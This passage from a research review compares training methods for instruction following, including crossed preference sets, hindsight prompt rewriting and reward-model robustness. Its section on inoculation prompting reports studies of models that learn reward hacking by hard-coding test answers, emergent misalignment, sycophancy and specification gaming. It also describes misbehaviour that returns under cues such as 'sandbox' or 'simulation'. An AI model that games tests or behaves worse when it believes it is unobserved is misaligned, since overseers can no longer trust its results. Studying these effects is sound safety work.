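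Two of these three instructions, deleting a constraint and adding one, should rarely yield a true crossed set. If an answer satisfies every constraint, deleting one cannot make it fail. Adding a constraint can, but the new answer then usually satisfies the old prompt as well. For example, suppose the original prompt asks for an explanation under 50 words, and the edit adds that it must mention sunlight. A 45-word answer that mentions sunlight is right for both prompts. Li and colleagues describe IOPO as covering only disjoint edits. Its loss assumes such edits, but these two instructions should rarely produce them. The final check may have removed some of the bad sets, though the same model did the checking.

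Coupling may help with such sets. The two answers are equally good under the original prompt, but a separate DPO pair would label the old one better and teach the policy to avoid mentioning sunlight. IOPO only requires the matched group to be better in total. If each satisfied combination is worth 1 point, the matched group has 2 points and the mismatched group has 1, so the label is still correct. The loss also pushes the tied answers apart, but it can stop once the margin under the other prompt is large enough. Nobody has tested whether this explains any of IOPO's advantage.

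### Results, and what the data contributed

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. IFEval uses code to check responses, while GPT-4o judged the responses on TRACE and CFBench. For TRACE and CFBench, the table gives the share of prompts for which every requirement was met. For ComplexBench, it gives the share of individual requirements met. The last column averages all eight scores they report, some of which are different measures from the same benchmark.

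| Qwen2-7B | TRACE, several constraints | IFEval, strict | CFBench | ComplexBench | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5 | 51.6 | 39.1 | 68.1 | 58.5 |
| DPO, ordinary data | 67.2 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 70.9 | 63.9 |
| Crossed sets, response-fixed pairs | 66.7 | 55.1 | 46.6 | 71.0 | 64.6 |
| Crossed sets, same-prompt pairs | 67.1 | 56.7 | 46.8 | 71.3 | 65.2 |
| Crossed sets, IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 66.7 |

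| Llama-3.1-8B | TRACE, several constraints | IFEval, strict | CFBench | ComplexBench | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.9 | 74.3 | 35.7 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| DPO, ordinary data | 69.2 | 71.5 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| Crossed sets, response-fixed pairs | 69.6 | 77.3 | 48.6 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Crossed sets, same-prompt pairs | 69.0 | 77.9 | 48.3 | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| Crossed sets, IOPO | 70.7 | 78.2 | 49.9 | 71.8 | 72.0 |

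IOPO beat DPO on every measure, by an average of 2.8 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The rows for same-prompt pairs show DPO trained on the crossed sets. Comparing them with DPO on ordinary data gives the part of that lead due to the data, and comparing them with IOPO gives the part due to the loss.

On strict IFEval, the data added 4.0 points for Qwen and 6.4 for Llama, while the loss added 3.2 and 0.3. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the loss accounts for about 17 more correct responses from Qwen and 2 from Llama. On TRACE prompts with several constraints, the data made almost no difference, while the loss added 1.8 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. Averaged over all eight scores, the data and the loss contributed roughly equally. Each setting has one score, so it's hard to say how much of a gain of 1 or 2 points would appear again in another training run.

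Crossed data made the clearest difference on Llama's IFEval score. Every method that didn't use it, including supervised fine-tuning and three preference methods, left Llama below its starting score of 74.3. All three kinds of training on crossed data raised the score by at least 3 points.

The DPO baseline doesn't isolate the effect of changing the prompt. For its rejected responses, the team asked Qwen2-72B to write an answer that complied worse with the constraints than the original. Such an answer may be bad in obvious ways, so a policy could learn to avoid clumsy or careless writing without learning to follow the constraints. In a crossed set, the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different prompt. Crossed sets also add a second prompt and a second preferred answer for each original. The gain could therefore come from harder rejected responses, from more varied prompts,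 or from having each response preferred under one prompt and rejected under the other. A fairer baseline would train on both the original and edited prompts, with well-written rejected responses that are never preferred under another prompt.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether IOPO outscored DPO only because it processed more text. They split each crossed set into two ordinary DPO pairs, so that both methods trained on the same number of tokens, and IOPO still scored higher. Training on the split data raised Qwen's IFEval score above the original DPO baseline but lowered two of its three CFBench scores. Judging by its description, this control is the same as the "same-prompt pairs" condition in the tables, so it is probably not separate evidence for the coupled loss.

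### Why response-fixed pairs worked

On average, the policies trained on response-fixed pairs beat the DPO baseline on both models and scored within a point of those trained on same-prompt pairs. This is surprising because their loss leaves out $\log Z(x)$ and cannot correct a response bias.

The likely reason is that the team trained on response-fixed pairs for both responses. Together, these pairs raise and lower the same four probabilities as the same-prompt pairs, initially with the same weights. The comparison therefore tests two ways of weighting nearly the same update. It doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained on only one response from each set. That policy would learn what not to write under the edited prompt, but would never be trained on a correct answer to it.

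A cheaper version of IOPO comes closer to that case. It drops $\Pi_2$ and trains on

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(2g_{11} - g_{12} - g_{21})\big)$$

This lighter version never pairs the edited prompt with its own answer. It also leaves $\log Z(x_1) - \log Z(x_2)$ uncancelled, although Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this. It still beat DPO by an average of 2.0 points and trailed full IOPO by only 0.5, so the missing term doesn't seem to have hurt performance much in these experiments. The theoretical objection is correct, but the labels record only which combination is better, not by how much, so an error in the size of a margin may matter less than the derivation suggests.

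### Memory and time

IOPO processes four combinations of prompt and response at once. With the same batch size, supervised fine-tuning took 14.5 hours, DPO 26.3 and IOPO 34.3. DPO needed about twice as much memory as fine-tuning, and IOPO about four times as much. A version of IOPO that uses less memory needs about 1.5 times as much as DPO. The finished model runs at the same speed after any of these methods.

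Separate DPO pairs avoid most of the extra memory, because the two halves of a crossed set don't have to be in the same batch. For Llama on IFEval, they scored within 0.3 points of IOPO, so they would have been the better choice. For Qwen, IOPO's 3.2 extra points might justify the extra memory.

### Later work mostly keeps the pairs separate

IOPO appeared as a preprint in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues published a revised version at the ACL conference in July 2025. No independent team appears to have repeated its experiments on text, and the two closest successors don't use it as a baseline in their main results.

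Li and colleagues use ordinary losses on each prompt. They criticize IOPO for its narrow range of edits and for not checking each constraint separately. Their results suggest that crossed data can help without a coupled loss, or even without explicit pairs. With KTO, their data raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 55.3 to 63.3, close to the result with DPO, while AutoIF's data raised it to 61.4. The IOPO experiments also used Llama-3.1-8B, but with different training prompts, and the two studies share only one test, IFEval, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable.

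*Reverse Preference Optimization*, from the same Alibaba laboratory as IOPO, also returns to separate pairs. Huang and colleagues rewrite the prompt so that the preferred response satisfies every constraint, and then train on

$$-\log \sigma(d - \gamma k)$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary DPO margin under the rewritten prompt, $k$ is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. The required lead therefore grows with the number of differing constraints. The team tested Llama-3.1-8B on two benchmarks of conversations with several turns. On SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps following a system prompt (standing instructions set before the conversation), the method averaged 67.1, compared with 62.5 for DPO and 63.3 for KTO. On Multi-IF it averaged 69.2, compared with 66.7 for DPO and 68.8 for KTO, so its advantage over KTO was small. The rewritten prompts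 and the required lead were introduced together, so these figures don't separate their effects.

A related design changes the prompt but not which response is preferred. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same correct and incorrect responses with four versions of a problem's prompt, which contain misleading, correct, irrelevant or no added context. It uses standard DPO to train the model to prefer the correct response in all four cases. A policy could satisfy all four comparisons by ignoring the added context, which is right when the context is misleading but would be a failure if the context contained a new constraint.

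## Rewriting the instruction to fit a response already given

The methods so far change a requirement in the prompt and then look for responses that fit each version. A developer can also keep a failed response and change the prompt until the response satisfies it. For example, a 120-word answer that fails "under 50 words" is a correct answer to "at least 100 words". This saves a lot of sampling, because a model that rarely satisfies six constraints at once will usually satisfy some of them. But the rewriting can leave traces in the prompt, and a model might learn those instead of the requirements.

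### Where the idea came from

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent may fail many times before it earns any reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay in 2017 to learn from these failures. *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) describes the method as storing each attempt twice, once with its original goal and once with that goal replaced by a state the agent reached later in the attempt. The second copy therefore counts as a success.

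A goal stated in words has to be written, unlike a position, which can serve as a goal directly. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin et al., 2019) trained a second network to write the new instruction, using the agent's own successes as examples. The agent moved around a grid and fetched objects such as "a tiny light blue ball". Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded about 10% of the time after 5 million steps. With perfect relabeling the agent quickly reached 40%, and with the learned relabeler it did nearly as well. The labels didn't need to be very accurate, since the agent performed 80% as well as with perfect labels even when each of the four attributes in a label had a 50% chance of being wrong, which left only about 6% of labels entirely right.

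Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, brought relabeling to language models. (This is not the team behind IOPO.) They sampled answers to reasoning problems, used a script to rewrite each instruction according to whether the answer was right, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Over 12 tasks their model averaged 67.7%, compared with 56.2% for a method that trained only on the correct answers. Their loss also contained a response-fixed comparison:

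$$-\log \frac{P(o_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_k P(o_i \mid x_k)}$$

Here $o_i$ is an output, $x_i$ is the question and instruction it belongs to, and the sum runs over all the questions and instructions in the batch. The term penalizes a model that gives the same output whatever the instruction. But the other prompts in a batch contain different questions, so the topic alone will often show which prompt an output belongs to. The team tested the method with several other parts removed, but never with this term removed, so the term's contribution is unknown.

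### Turning failed constraints into their opposites

Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) builds preference pairs by rewriting the prompt to fit responses already sampled. Huang and colleagues sample five responses at each turn of a conversation and have GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response meets each constraint. For any two responses that differ in which constraints they meet, a language model writes two new versions of the prompt, one to fit each response. Each version replaces every constraint that its response broke with the opposite constraint.

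Suppose the prompt asks the model to explain why the sky is blue in fewer than 50 words, include the word "sunlight" and end with a question. Response 1 has 40 words but doesn't include "sunlight" or end with a question. Response 2 includes "sunlight" but has 120 words and doesn't end with a question.

| | Original prompt | Rewritten for response 1 | Rewritten for response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | under 50 words | under 50 words | at least 50 words |
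| "sunlight" | include it | leave it out | include it |
| Ending | a question | not a question | not a question |

Each response satisfies its own rewritten prompt and breaks two constraints of the other, so the four prompt-response pairs form a crossed set. This pattern always holds if the judgments and the opposites are correct, because the rewritten prompts differ exactly where the responses do. If both responses satisfy a constraint, both prompts keep it, and if both break it, both prompts use its opposite. If only one response satisfies it, that response's prompt keeps it and the other prompt uses its opposite.

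The crossed set need not include the original prompt, and in this example it doesn't. Counting satisfied constraints also couldn't have picked a winner for that prompt, since each response satisfies one of its three constraints.

RPO trains on the two same-prompt pairs in the set, and a policy that considers only the response or only the prompt cannot get both right. But when the prompts differ on several constraints, a policy can get both right by checking only one constraint, such as the word limit.

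Reversal considerably reduces the sampling needed, because it rewrites the instruction so that every winner meets all the constraints. Without reversal, when the team sampled five responses from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 5,000 queries, they could build a pair whose winner met every constraint for 59% of the queries with fewer than five constraints, and for only 23% of those with five or more.

### How much the reversal contributed

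RPO also scored higher than DPO on SysBench and Multi-IF with three other models. The SysBench column averages three measures: constraints satisfied, responses that satisfy every constraint, and how long a conversation continues before the first failure.

| | SysBench: start | DPO | RPO | Multi-IF: start | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
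| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

An ablation removed the lead that RPO requires between the two responses, to isolate the effect of the rewritten prompts. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 65.5 on SysBench and 68.1 on Multi-IF, so the rewriting accounts for about 3.0 of the 4.6 points gained over DPO on SysBench and 1.5 of the 2.5 on Multi-IF. The benefit of the required lead is less certain. The SysBench score rose to 66.1 with a lead of 0.01 and 67.1 with 0.05, but was only 65.1 to 65.5 with leads from 0.10 to 0.20.

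RPO also had more data than DPO, because nearly any two responses yield two pairs. Judging by the scores, the main results for Llama-3.1-8B compare 20,000 RPO pairs with 5,000 DPO pairs. Extra data didn't help DPO, which scored 62.5 with both 5,000 and 20,000 pairs. RPO scored 66.2 with 5,000 pairs. If the team drew those 5,000 at random from the 20,000, about three quarters of them were missing the other pair from their crossed set, which suggests that the model doesn't have to train on both pairs from a set. The data as a whole would still have contained similar responses that were preferred under some prompts and rejected under others. Nobody deliberately trained on only one pair from every set, which would have tested this directly.

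Huang and colleagues also edited prompts in hindsight for their KTO baseline. The good example was the best response, with the constraints it failed deleted from the prompt, and the bad example was the worst response, with the constraints it satisfied deleted. On Llama-3.1-8B, this baseline nearly matched RPO on Multi-IF but not on SysBench. Reversing constraints may work better than deleting them, though the two methods also use different losses.

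Pairs that differed on only one constraint gave the worst results. In a comparison of three sets of 5,000 pairs, 67.7% of responses on SysBench satisfied every constraint after training on pairs with one difference, compared with 70.3% for two differences and 69.9% for three or more. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors by the judge. If two responses differ on one constraint and the judge gets it wrong, the label is wrong too, whereas a pair with three differences can still be labeled correctly after one mistake. Kim and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with checks written in code, so judging errors may not fully explain the result.

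### Opposites that are not opposite

Reversing a constraint depends on the language model finding its exact opposite. In a manual check of 500 reversed constraints, 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% had slight errors and 8.4% were unacceptable. The remaining 2.4% came from constraints that have no opposite, such as one naming the target audience.

The unacceptable reversals failed in two ways. The model turned "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" into a demand for a period, but a reply ending in a question mark breaks both instructions, so the winner still breaks its prompt. It also turned "at least one metaphor" into a maximum of one, but a reply with exactly one metaphor satisfies both, so a tie can be recorded as a win.

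Errors add up when a response fails several constraints. If 89.2% of reversals are usable and errors are independent, a prompt with three reversals will have all three usable 71% of the time. But one bad reversal does less damage in a pair with several differences, because the winner is still ahead on the others.

Some rewritten prompts correctly reverse a requirement but ask for something few users would request. One required the topic to be "vague so that users do not understand the rating criteria". Training on such requests did not obviously harm Llama-3.1-8B's other abilities. Its GSM8K score rose from 87.5 to 88.1, and its score on a coding test stayed at about 68.

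### Deleting the constraints that failed

*Replay Failures as Successes* deletes failed constraints instead of reversing them, and does so during reinforcement learning. Its method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), has four steps.

1. The policy writes six responses to a prompt. Each earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise.
2. The method selects two of the failures.
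3. It removes from the prompt the constraints that each selected response broke, and gives the response a reward of 1 under the shortened prompt.
4. The policy trains on the six original examples and the two replayed ones.

Rewriting the instruction helps most when every response fails. If six responses all get a reward of 0, the policy can't learn anything from comparing them. Adding two replays with rewritten instructions and a reward of 1 raises the average to 0.25, which puts the replays above average and the failures below it.

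To select failures, the method adds the policy's uncertainty about the response to a weight times the share of constraints satisfied. The weight starts at 2 and grows by 5% a step, reaching 263 after 100 steps. This favors responses the policy was unsure about early in training, and responses that satisfy most of the constraints later. The published formula sums the uncertainty over every token, so it also favors long responses early on.

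Training raises the probability of a replayed response $y$ under the shortened prompt $x'$ and lowers it under the original prompt $x$. The paper calls this an instruction-level preference and writes it as

$$u\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x') - v\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are positive weights that depend on the rewards. This is a response-fixed pair, but without the sigmoid that makes DPO lose interest in a pair once the lead is large. The published proof counts the policy's own probability twice, but the directions of the two pushes follow from the rewards alone.

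The paper compares HiR with two kinds of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. One rewards a response only if it satisfies every constraint, while the other gives a reward equal to the share of constraints satisfied. The comparison also includes a version of HiR that chooses failed responses at random. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the response satisfied every constraint, averaged over seven benchmarks.

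| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Reward for satisfying everything | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Reward for the share satisfied | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| HiR, random failures | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| HiR | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

HiR scored 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than the constraint-level reward, and replaying randomly chosen failures produced at least half of that gain on each model. The rewriting therefore matters at least as much as the selection formula.

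Part of the improvement over the starting models comes from overlap between the training and test material. The training data drew on MulDimIF, one of the seven benchmarks, where Llama rose from 35.8 to 84.9. On IFBench, whose constraints are new, HiR beat the constraint-level reward by 3.6 to 4.2 points, or about 11 to 12 of its 294 prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft constraints in both training and testing, so some of the gain on those may come from fitting that model's judgments. The baselines were trained with the same judge, so this is a weaker objection to HiR's lead over them.

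### Short prompts that always win

HiR's rewritten prompt always has fewer constraints than the original and a reward of 1. The team also discarded original training prompts with fewer than five constraints. Every prompt in the training data with fewer than five constraints is therefore a rewritten one, paired with a response that receives a reward of 1.

This would give a reward model a perfect shortcut that depends only on the prompt. A policy can't exploit it as directly because its probabilities over all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so it can't make every response more likely just because the prompt is short.

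A model trained this way could still learn a rule that combines the length of the prompt with the kind of response. Suppose a model usually writes 120 words, even when the prompt sets a limit of 50. Training rewards its 120-word answers under short prompts, where the limit has been removed, and penalizes them under long prompts, which still contain the limit. Writing 120 words when the prompt is short and fewer when it is long would fit these examples as well as obeying the limit does. A model that learned this rule would fail on a short prompt whose only constraint was a limit of 50 words.

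The results are some evidence against a severe version of this problem. IFEval prompts can have as few as one constraint, so a policy that followed short prompts less reliably should score badly there. HiR raised IFEval scores by 12.4, 8.4 and 2.9 points on the three models, more than either kind of ordinary reinforcement learning did. But the paper doesn't break down scores by the number of constraints, and it has no control for shorter prompts. One such control would keep the number of constraints constant by replacing each failed constraint with one that the response satisfies, as RPO's reversals already do.

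In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the rewritten instruction matters. They trained robot policies that take instructions in words. A separate model watched a video of a failed attempt and wrote an instruction describing what the robot had done. If the robot put tape in the bowl when told to put a green container there, the new instruction might be "put the tape in the bowl". On a physical robot, success at the original task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for reinforcement learning without the rewriting.

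The team then tested which parts of the method mattered. Paraphrasing the original instruction, rescoring the attempts without rewriting the instruction, and assigning random rewards each added little. In a simulated task of closing a microwave door, they shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts while keeping the movements and rewards the same, and success fell from 94% to 0%. The policy therefore needed instructions that matched its behaviour, not just extra rewards.

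This method also avoids a weakness of HiR, in which a shortened prompt guarantees a reward. The method scores every attempt in a group against the same new instruction, so some attempts succeed and others fail. HiR could do the same by checking all six responses against each shortened prompt, since some of them would probably fail.

### What the attention maps can show

*Replay Failures as Successes* also shows, for two prompts, the average attention each word receives while the model writes its response. One prompt asks for a two-paragraph critique in capital letters, and the other asks for a list of pros and cons in JSON with two required keywords. After HiR, the words of the constraints receive more attention than they did in the starting model or after training with constraint-level rewards, and less useful words such as "me" receive less.

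Two prompts can illustrate a pattern but are too few to establish it. The paper doesn't explain how the prompts were chosen, give an average over a benchmark, or compare responses that satisfied the constraint with responses that broke it. Even a general rise in attention to constraints would be only weak evidence of compliance.

A second measurement covers the whole model but fits the paper's interpretation less well. HiR changed the value matrices in the attention layers more than any other component. In these layers, the query and key matrices set how much weight each word gets, and the value matrices set what information passes along. The paper takes the result as a sign that training mainly improved how the model attends to its input. This could be right, since changes in early layers can alter the attention weights in later ones, but the result is at least as consistent with a change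 in how the model uses the words it attends to.

The improvement on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints is better evidence that the policy follows requirements. Changing one constraint in a prompt and checking whether the response changes with it would give even better evidence.

### Requesting the behaviour that nobody wants

RPO and HiR rewrite the prompt so that a model can learn something good from a flawed response. Inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025, rewrites the prompt to keep the model from adopting a response's undesirable trait in general. The response stays the same, but the new prompt asks for the trait, so that the model associates the trait with the request.

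In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the solutions to GSM8K problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used Spanish and capitals even on unrelated questions. When the team added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for testing, the model almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the training examples were in Spanish and half in French. A model fine-tuned on them without the system prompt answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, while a model trained with the prompt on only the Spanish examples reliably answered in French.

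The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less to learn. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish without the prompt and a 95% chance with it. The prompt cuts the loss for choosing Spanish from 4.6 to 0.05, so training does little to make Spanish more likely in general. The training responses are also in capitals, which the prompt doesn't mention, so the capitals are as surprising as before and the model learns them.

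Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed data. One was a set of programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer, a form of reward hacking. The researchers added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, Qwen-2-7B wrote correct solutions more often than before training, even though every training example was a hack.

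Another of their datasets, a set of restaurant reviews, contained a shortcut. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings, and the others always had low ones. The training prompt included the statement that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best such prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the biased data. A prompt that named the wrong category, such as shoe size, did much worse.

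Both teams used supervised fine-tuning with one response per prompt, not preference pairs. Of the combinations in a crossed set, the data contain only the unwanted response with the prompt that requests it, so the model sees no examples of what to do when the request is absent. The method relies on the model already behaving well in that case.

The same change of prompt is possible in reinforcement learning. The policy answers an ordinary prompt, and training then treats the answer as a response to a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour. According to Tan and colleagues, Azarbal and colleagues tried this in 2025 and called it recontextualization. They found that it could reduce specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but not its intent.

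### When the prompt fails to absorb the behaviour

The added prompt has to describe the behaviour. Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning greatly reduced these harmful answers, and so did a prompt describing code with subtle errors. A placebo prompt with similar wording but no mention of errors did not. However, models trained with the malicious prompt still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed.

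Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, Qwen-2-7B on the programming data, no prompt produced any hacking before training, though some still suppressed it afterwards. Small changes in wording could also make a large difference. In a test of whether models agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

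*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports the same difficulty with emergent misalignment. Its prompts often failed to bring out the harmful behaviour, perhaps because the untrained models refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villainous advisor.

The method can also weaken instruction following, which response-fixed training is meant to improve. When Wichers and colleagues added requests for mean replies to a Reddit dataset whose replies were not mean, the trained model's IFEval score fell, probably because training on responses that contradict their prompts rewards a model for ignoring the prompt. Adding hacking requests to the prompts for correct programming solutions had no such effect. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked. Preliminary runs suggested that longer training weakens inoculation's protection.

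### Behaviour that returns with a cue

Inoculated models can show the trained behaviour even when nobody asks for it, so they haven't tied it only to the request. Tan and colleagues brought back emergent misalignment in these models with system prompts about writing code. The prompts had never appeared in training and didn't ask for anything harmful. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also reports misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models under benign system prompts.

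*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured how strong such cues can be. It trained a model with system prompts that placed it in a "quarantine" environment, using a special token for the word. On one test, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 without a cue. Mentioning quarantine raised it to 0.51, and the related words "simulation" and "sandbox" raised it to 0.43 and 0.38. Negating the training prompt often still brought out the bad behaviour, which suggests that the model had learned to respond to the word regardless of whether the prompt affirmed or denied it. The strength of this effect varied widely between runs.

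This finding and the placebo result seem to conflict because they concern different stages of training. In the placebo result, the prompt's meaning decided whether inoculation worked. At the start of training, the model's existing understanding of the prompt determines how surprising the response is. By the end, the model has seen one kind of prompt with one kind of response many times, so a word from the prompt predicts the response as well as the prompt's meaning does.

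In experiments on Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the best predictor of whether a prompt would bring a behaviour back was how closely the prompt's internal representation resembled that of the training prompt. This similarity predicted the return of two behaviours better than similarity of wording or meaning did, but the evidence is correlational.

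One response is to use a cue that users can't type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaced the English request with a new token, trained it to stand for the behaviour and removed it before deployment. This worked better than other kinds of inoculation and reduced reward hacking, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment. Analysis of the model's activations indicates that the model retains the behaviour, but that users can't enter the inputs that trigger it.

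*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) instead changes the data, using the prompt that requests the unwanted trait only for examples that show it. The clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the request. The negations add examples that ordinary inoculation lacks, in which the prompt mentions the bad behaviour without asking for it and the response is good. If "You write every response in ALL CAPS" accompanies capitals and its negation accompanies normal text, the words "ALL CAPS" no longer predict the response, and the model has to use the whole instruction. The paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait while preserving the desired one.

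## Reward models trained to use the prompt

If a reward model's scores don't reflect a word limit in the prompt, they can't train a policy to follow it. Several methods try to make the scores depend more on the prompt. Most contrast a response's own prompt with an unrelated one, which mainly trains the reward model to check whether the response is on topic. A few keep the responses fixed and change the written rule for judging them, which is much closer to editing a constraint.

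### Estimating how much of a reward ignores the prompt

Mao and colleagues, who split a reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts, needed a way to measure the split in a real model. They work with the gap between two responses' scores, $\Delta r(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. Subtracting the prompt-free gap, $\delta$, must leave the two responses evenly matched on average over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \delta)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

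The remainder, $\Delta r(x) - \delta$, is the prompt-related gap.

The average falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so a binary search can find the right value. In the earlier example of a reward model with a length bonus of 3, the 120-word answer led by 1 point when the requirement was "under 50 words" and by 5 when it was "at least 100 words". The average is 0.86 at $\delta = 0$, 0.55 at 2.5, and 0.42 at 3.75. The search converges to 3, the length bonus.

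Real datasets rarely contain the same two responses under a second prompt, so Mao and colleagues borrow prompts from other examples in the data. They give the recorded prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight equally among the borrowed ones. Most borrowed prompts are about something else, so a preference counts as prompt-free if it stays the same when the topic changes. If a model scores long answers higher only when they are on topic, much of that preference will count as prompt-related, even if word limits in the prompt have no effect on its scores.

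Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to train on. Training on a pair corrects a bias when the gap favors the rejected response. When the gap strongly favors the preferred response, the bias already gives the right answer, and more training could strengthen it. The method therefore trains on pairs with small or negative gaps and puts the others back for later, up to a limited number of times. It doesn't use the prompt-related part as a reward, because the estimate is too rough.

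On the toy data in which the longer response won 80% of the pairs, this raised the average RewardBench score from 50.6 to 55.8. On the data with added length instructions and opposite labels, it raised the score from 46.4 to 51.6, still slightly below the 52.0 from the original data alone, so the edited prompts brought no benefit on this benchmark. The team didn't test whether the model had learned to follow the length instructions.

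With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82% for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral-7B. RRM, an older method that adds responses from other prompts, reached 77% and 70%.

### Ties under an unrelated prompt

RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds two kinds of answer pairs to the reward model's training data. In the first, an answer to the prompt is labeled better than an answer to a different prompt. In the second, neither answer addresses the prompt, and the pair is labeled a tie.

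In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) combined such ties with edits to the responses. In their method, Crome, a language model lists five qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy. It then improves a rejected answer, or worsens a preferred one, in one quality at a time. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair for the same prompt. Crome also moves pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, unchanged to an unrelated prompt and labels each pair a tie.

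The loss on a tie is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r) + \log\sigma(-\Delta r)\big]$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. (The paper's combined formula has an extra minus sign that would reward unequal scores, but its text makes clear that equal scores are the goal.) The word-counting reward model from the introduction scores the 120-word answer 8 points higher under any prompt, so its loss on a tie is 4.0.

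Training on a tie penalizes a length bonus and so reduces it, which training on a response-fixed pair does not do. The prompt has to be unrelated so that there is no good reason to prefer either answer.

But the tie only applies when both answers are off topic. Suppose a reward model gives every off-topic answer 0 points and every on-topic answer 0.1 points per word. It correctly scores both answers about the sky equally under a question about Roman roads. But when the user asks for an answer about the sky in under 50 words, it still scores the 120-word answer higher. Srivastava and colleagues write that ties should teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, but that doesn't help if a relevant answer uses bullet points against the user's instructions.

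A 55-word answer breaks a limit of 50 words but satisfies a limit of 60. A reward model can't learn this difference from unrelated prompts. Crome's rewrites don't provide this contrast either, because they change only the response.

### What the ties added

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. The table shows accuracy for models based on Gemma-2-9B. The pairwise models read both answers and choose one, while the scoring models rate each answer separately.

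| | RewardBench | Chat-Hard category | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, ordinary data | 81.2 | 63.6 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Scoring, ordinary data | 79.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
| Scoring, RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 65.7 |
| Scoring, Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench comes from the safety and reasoning categories. The Chat-Hard category is more relevant here because some of its rejected responses answer a similar but different instruction. Across three base models and both designs, Crome beat ordinary training on Chat-Hard by 7 to 17 points, but it beat RRM in only three of the six comparisons.

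reWordBench changes RewardBench's prompts and responses without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them. Crome's clear lead there shows that its verdicts are more stable when they should stay the same. The benchmark doesn't test whether a verdict changes when a requirement does.

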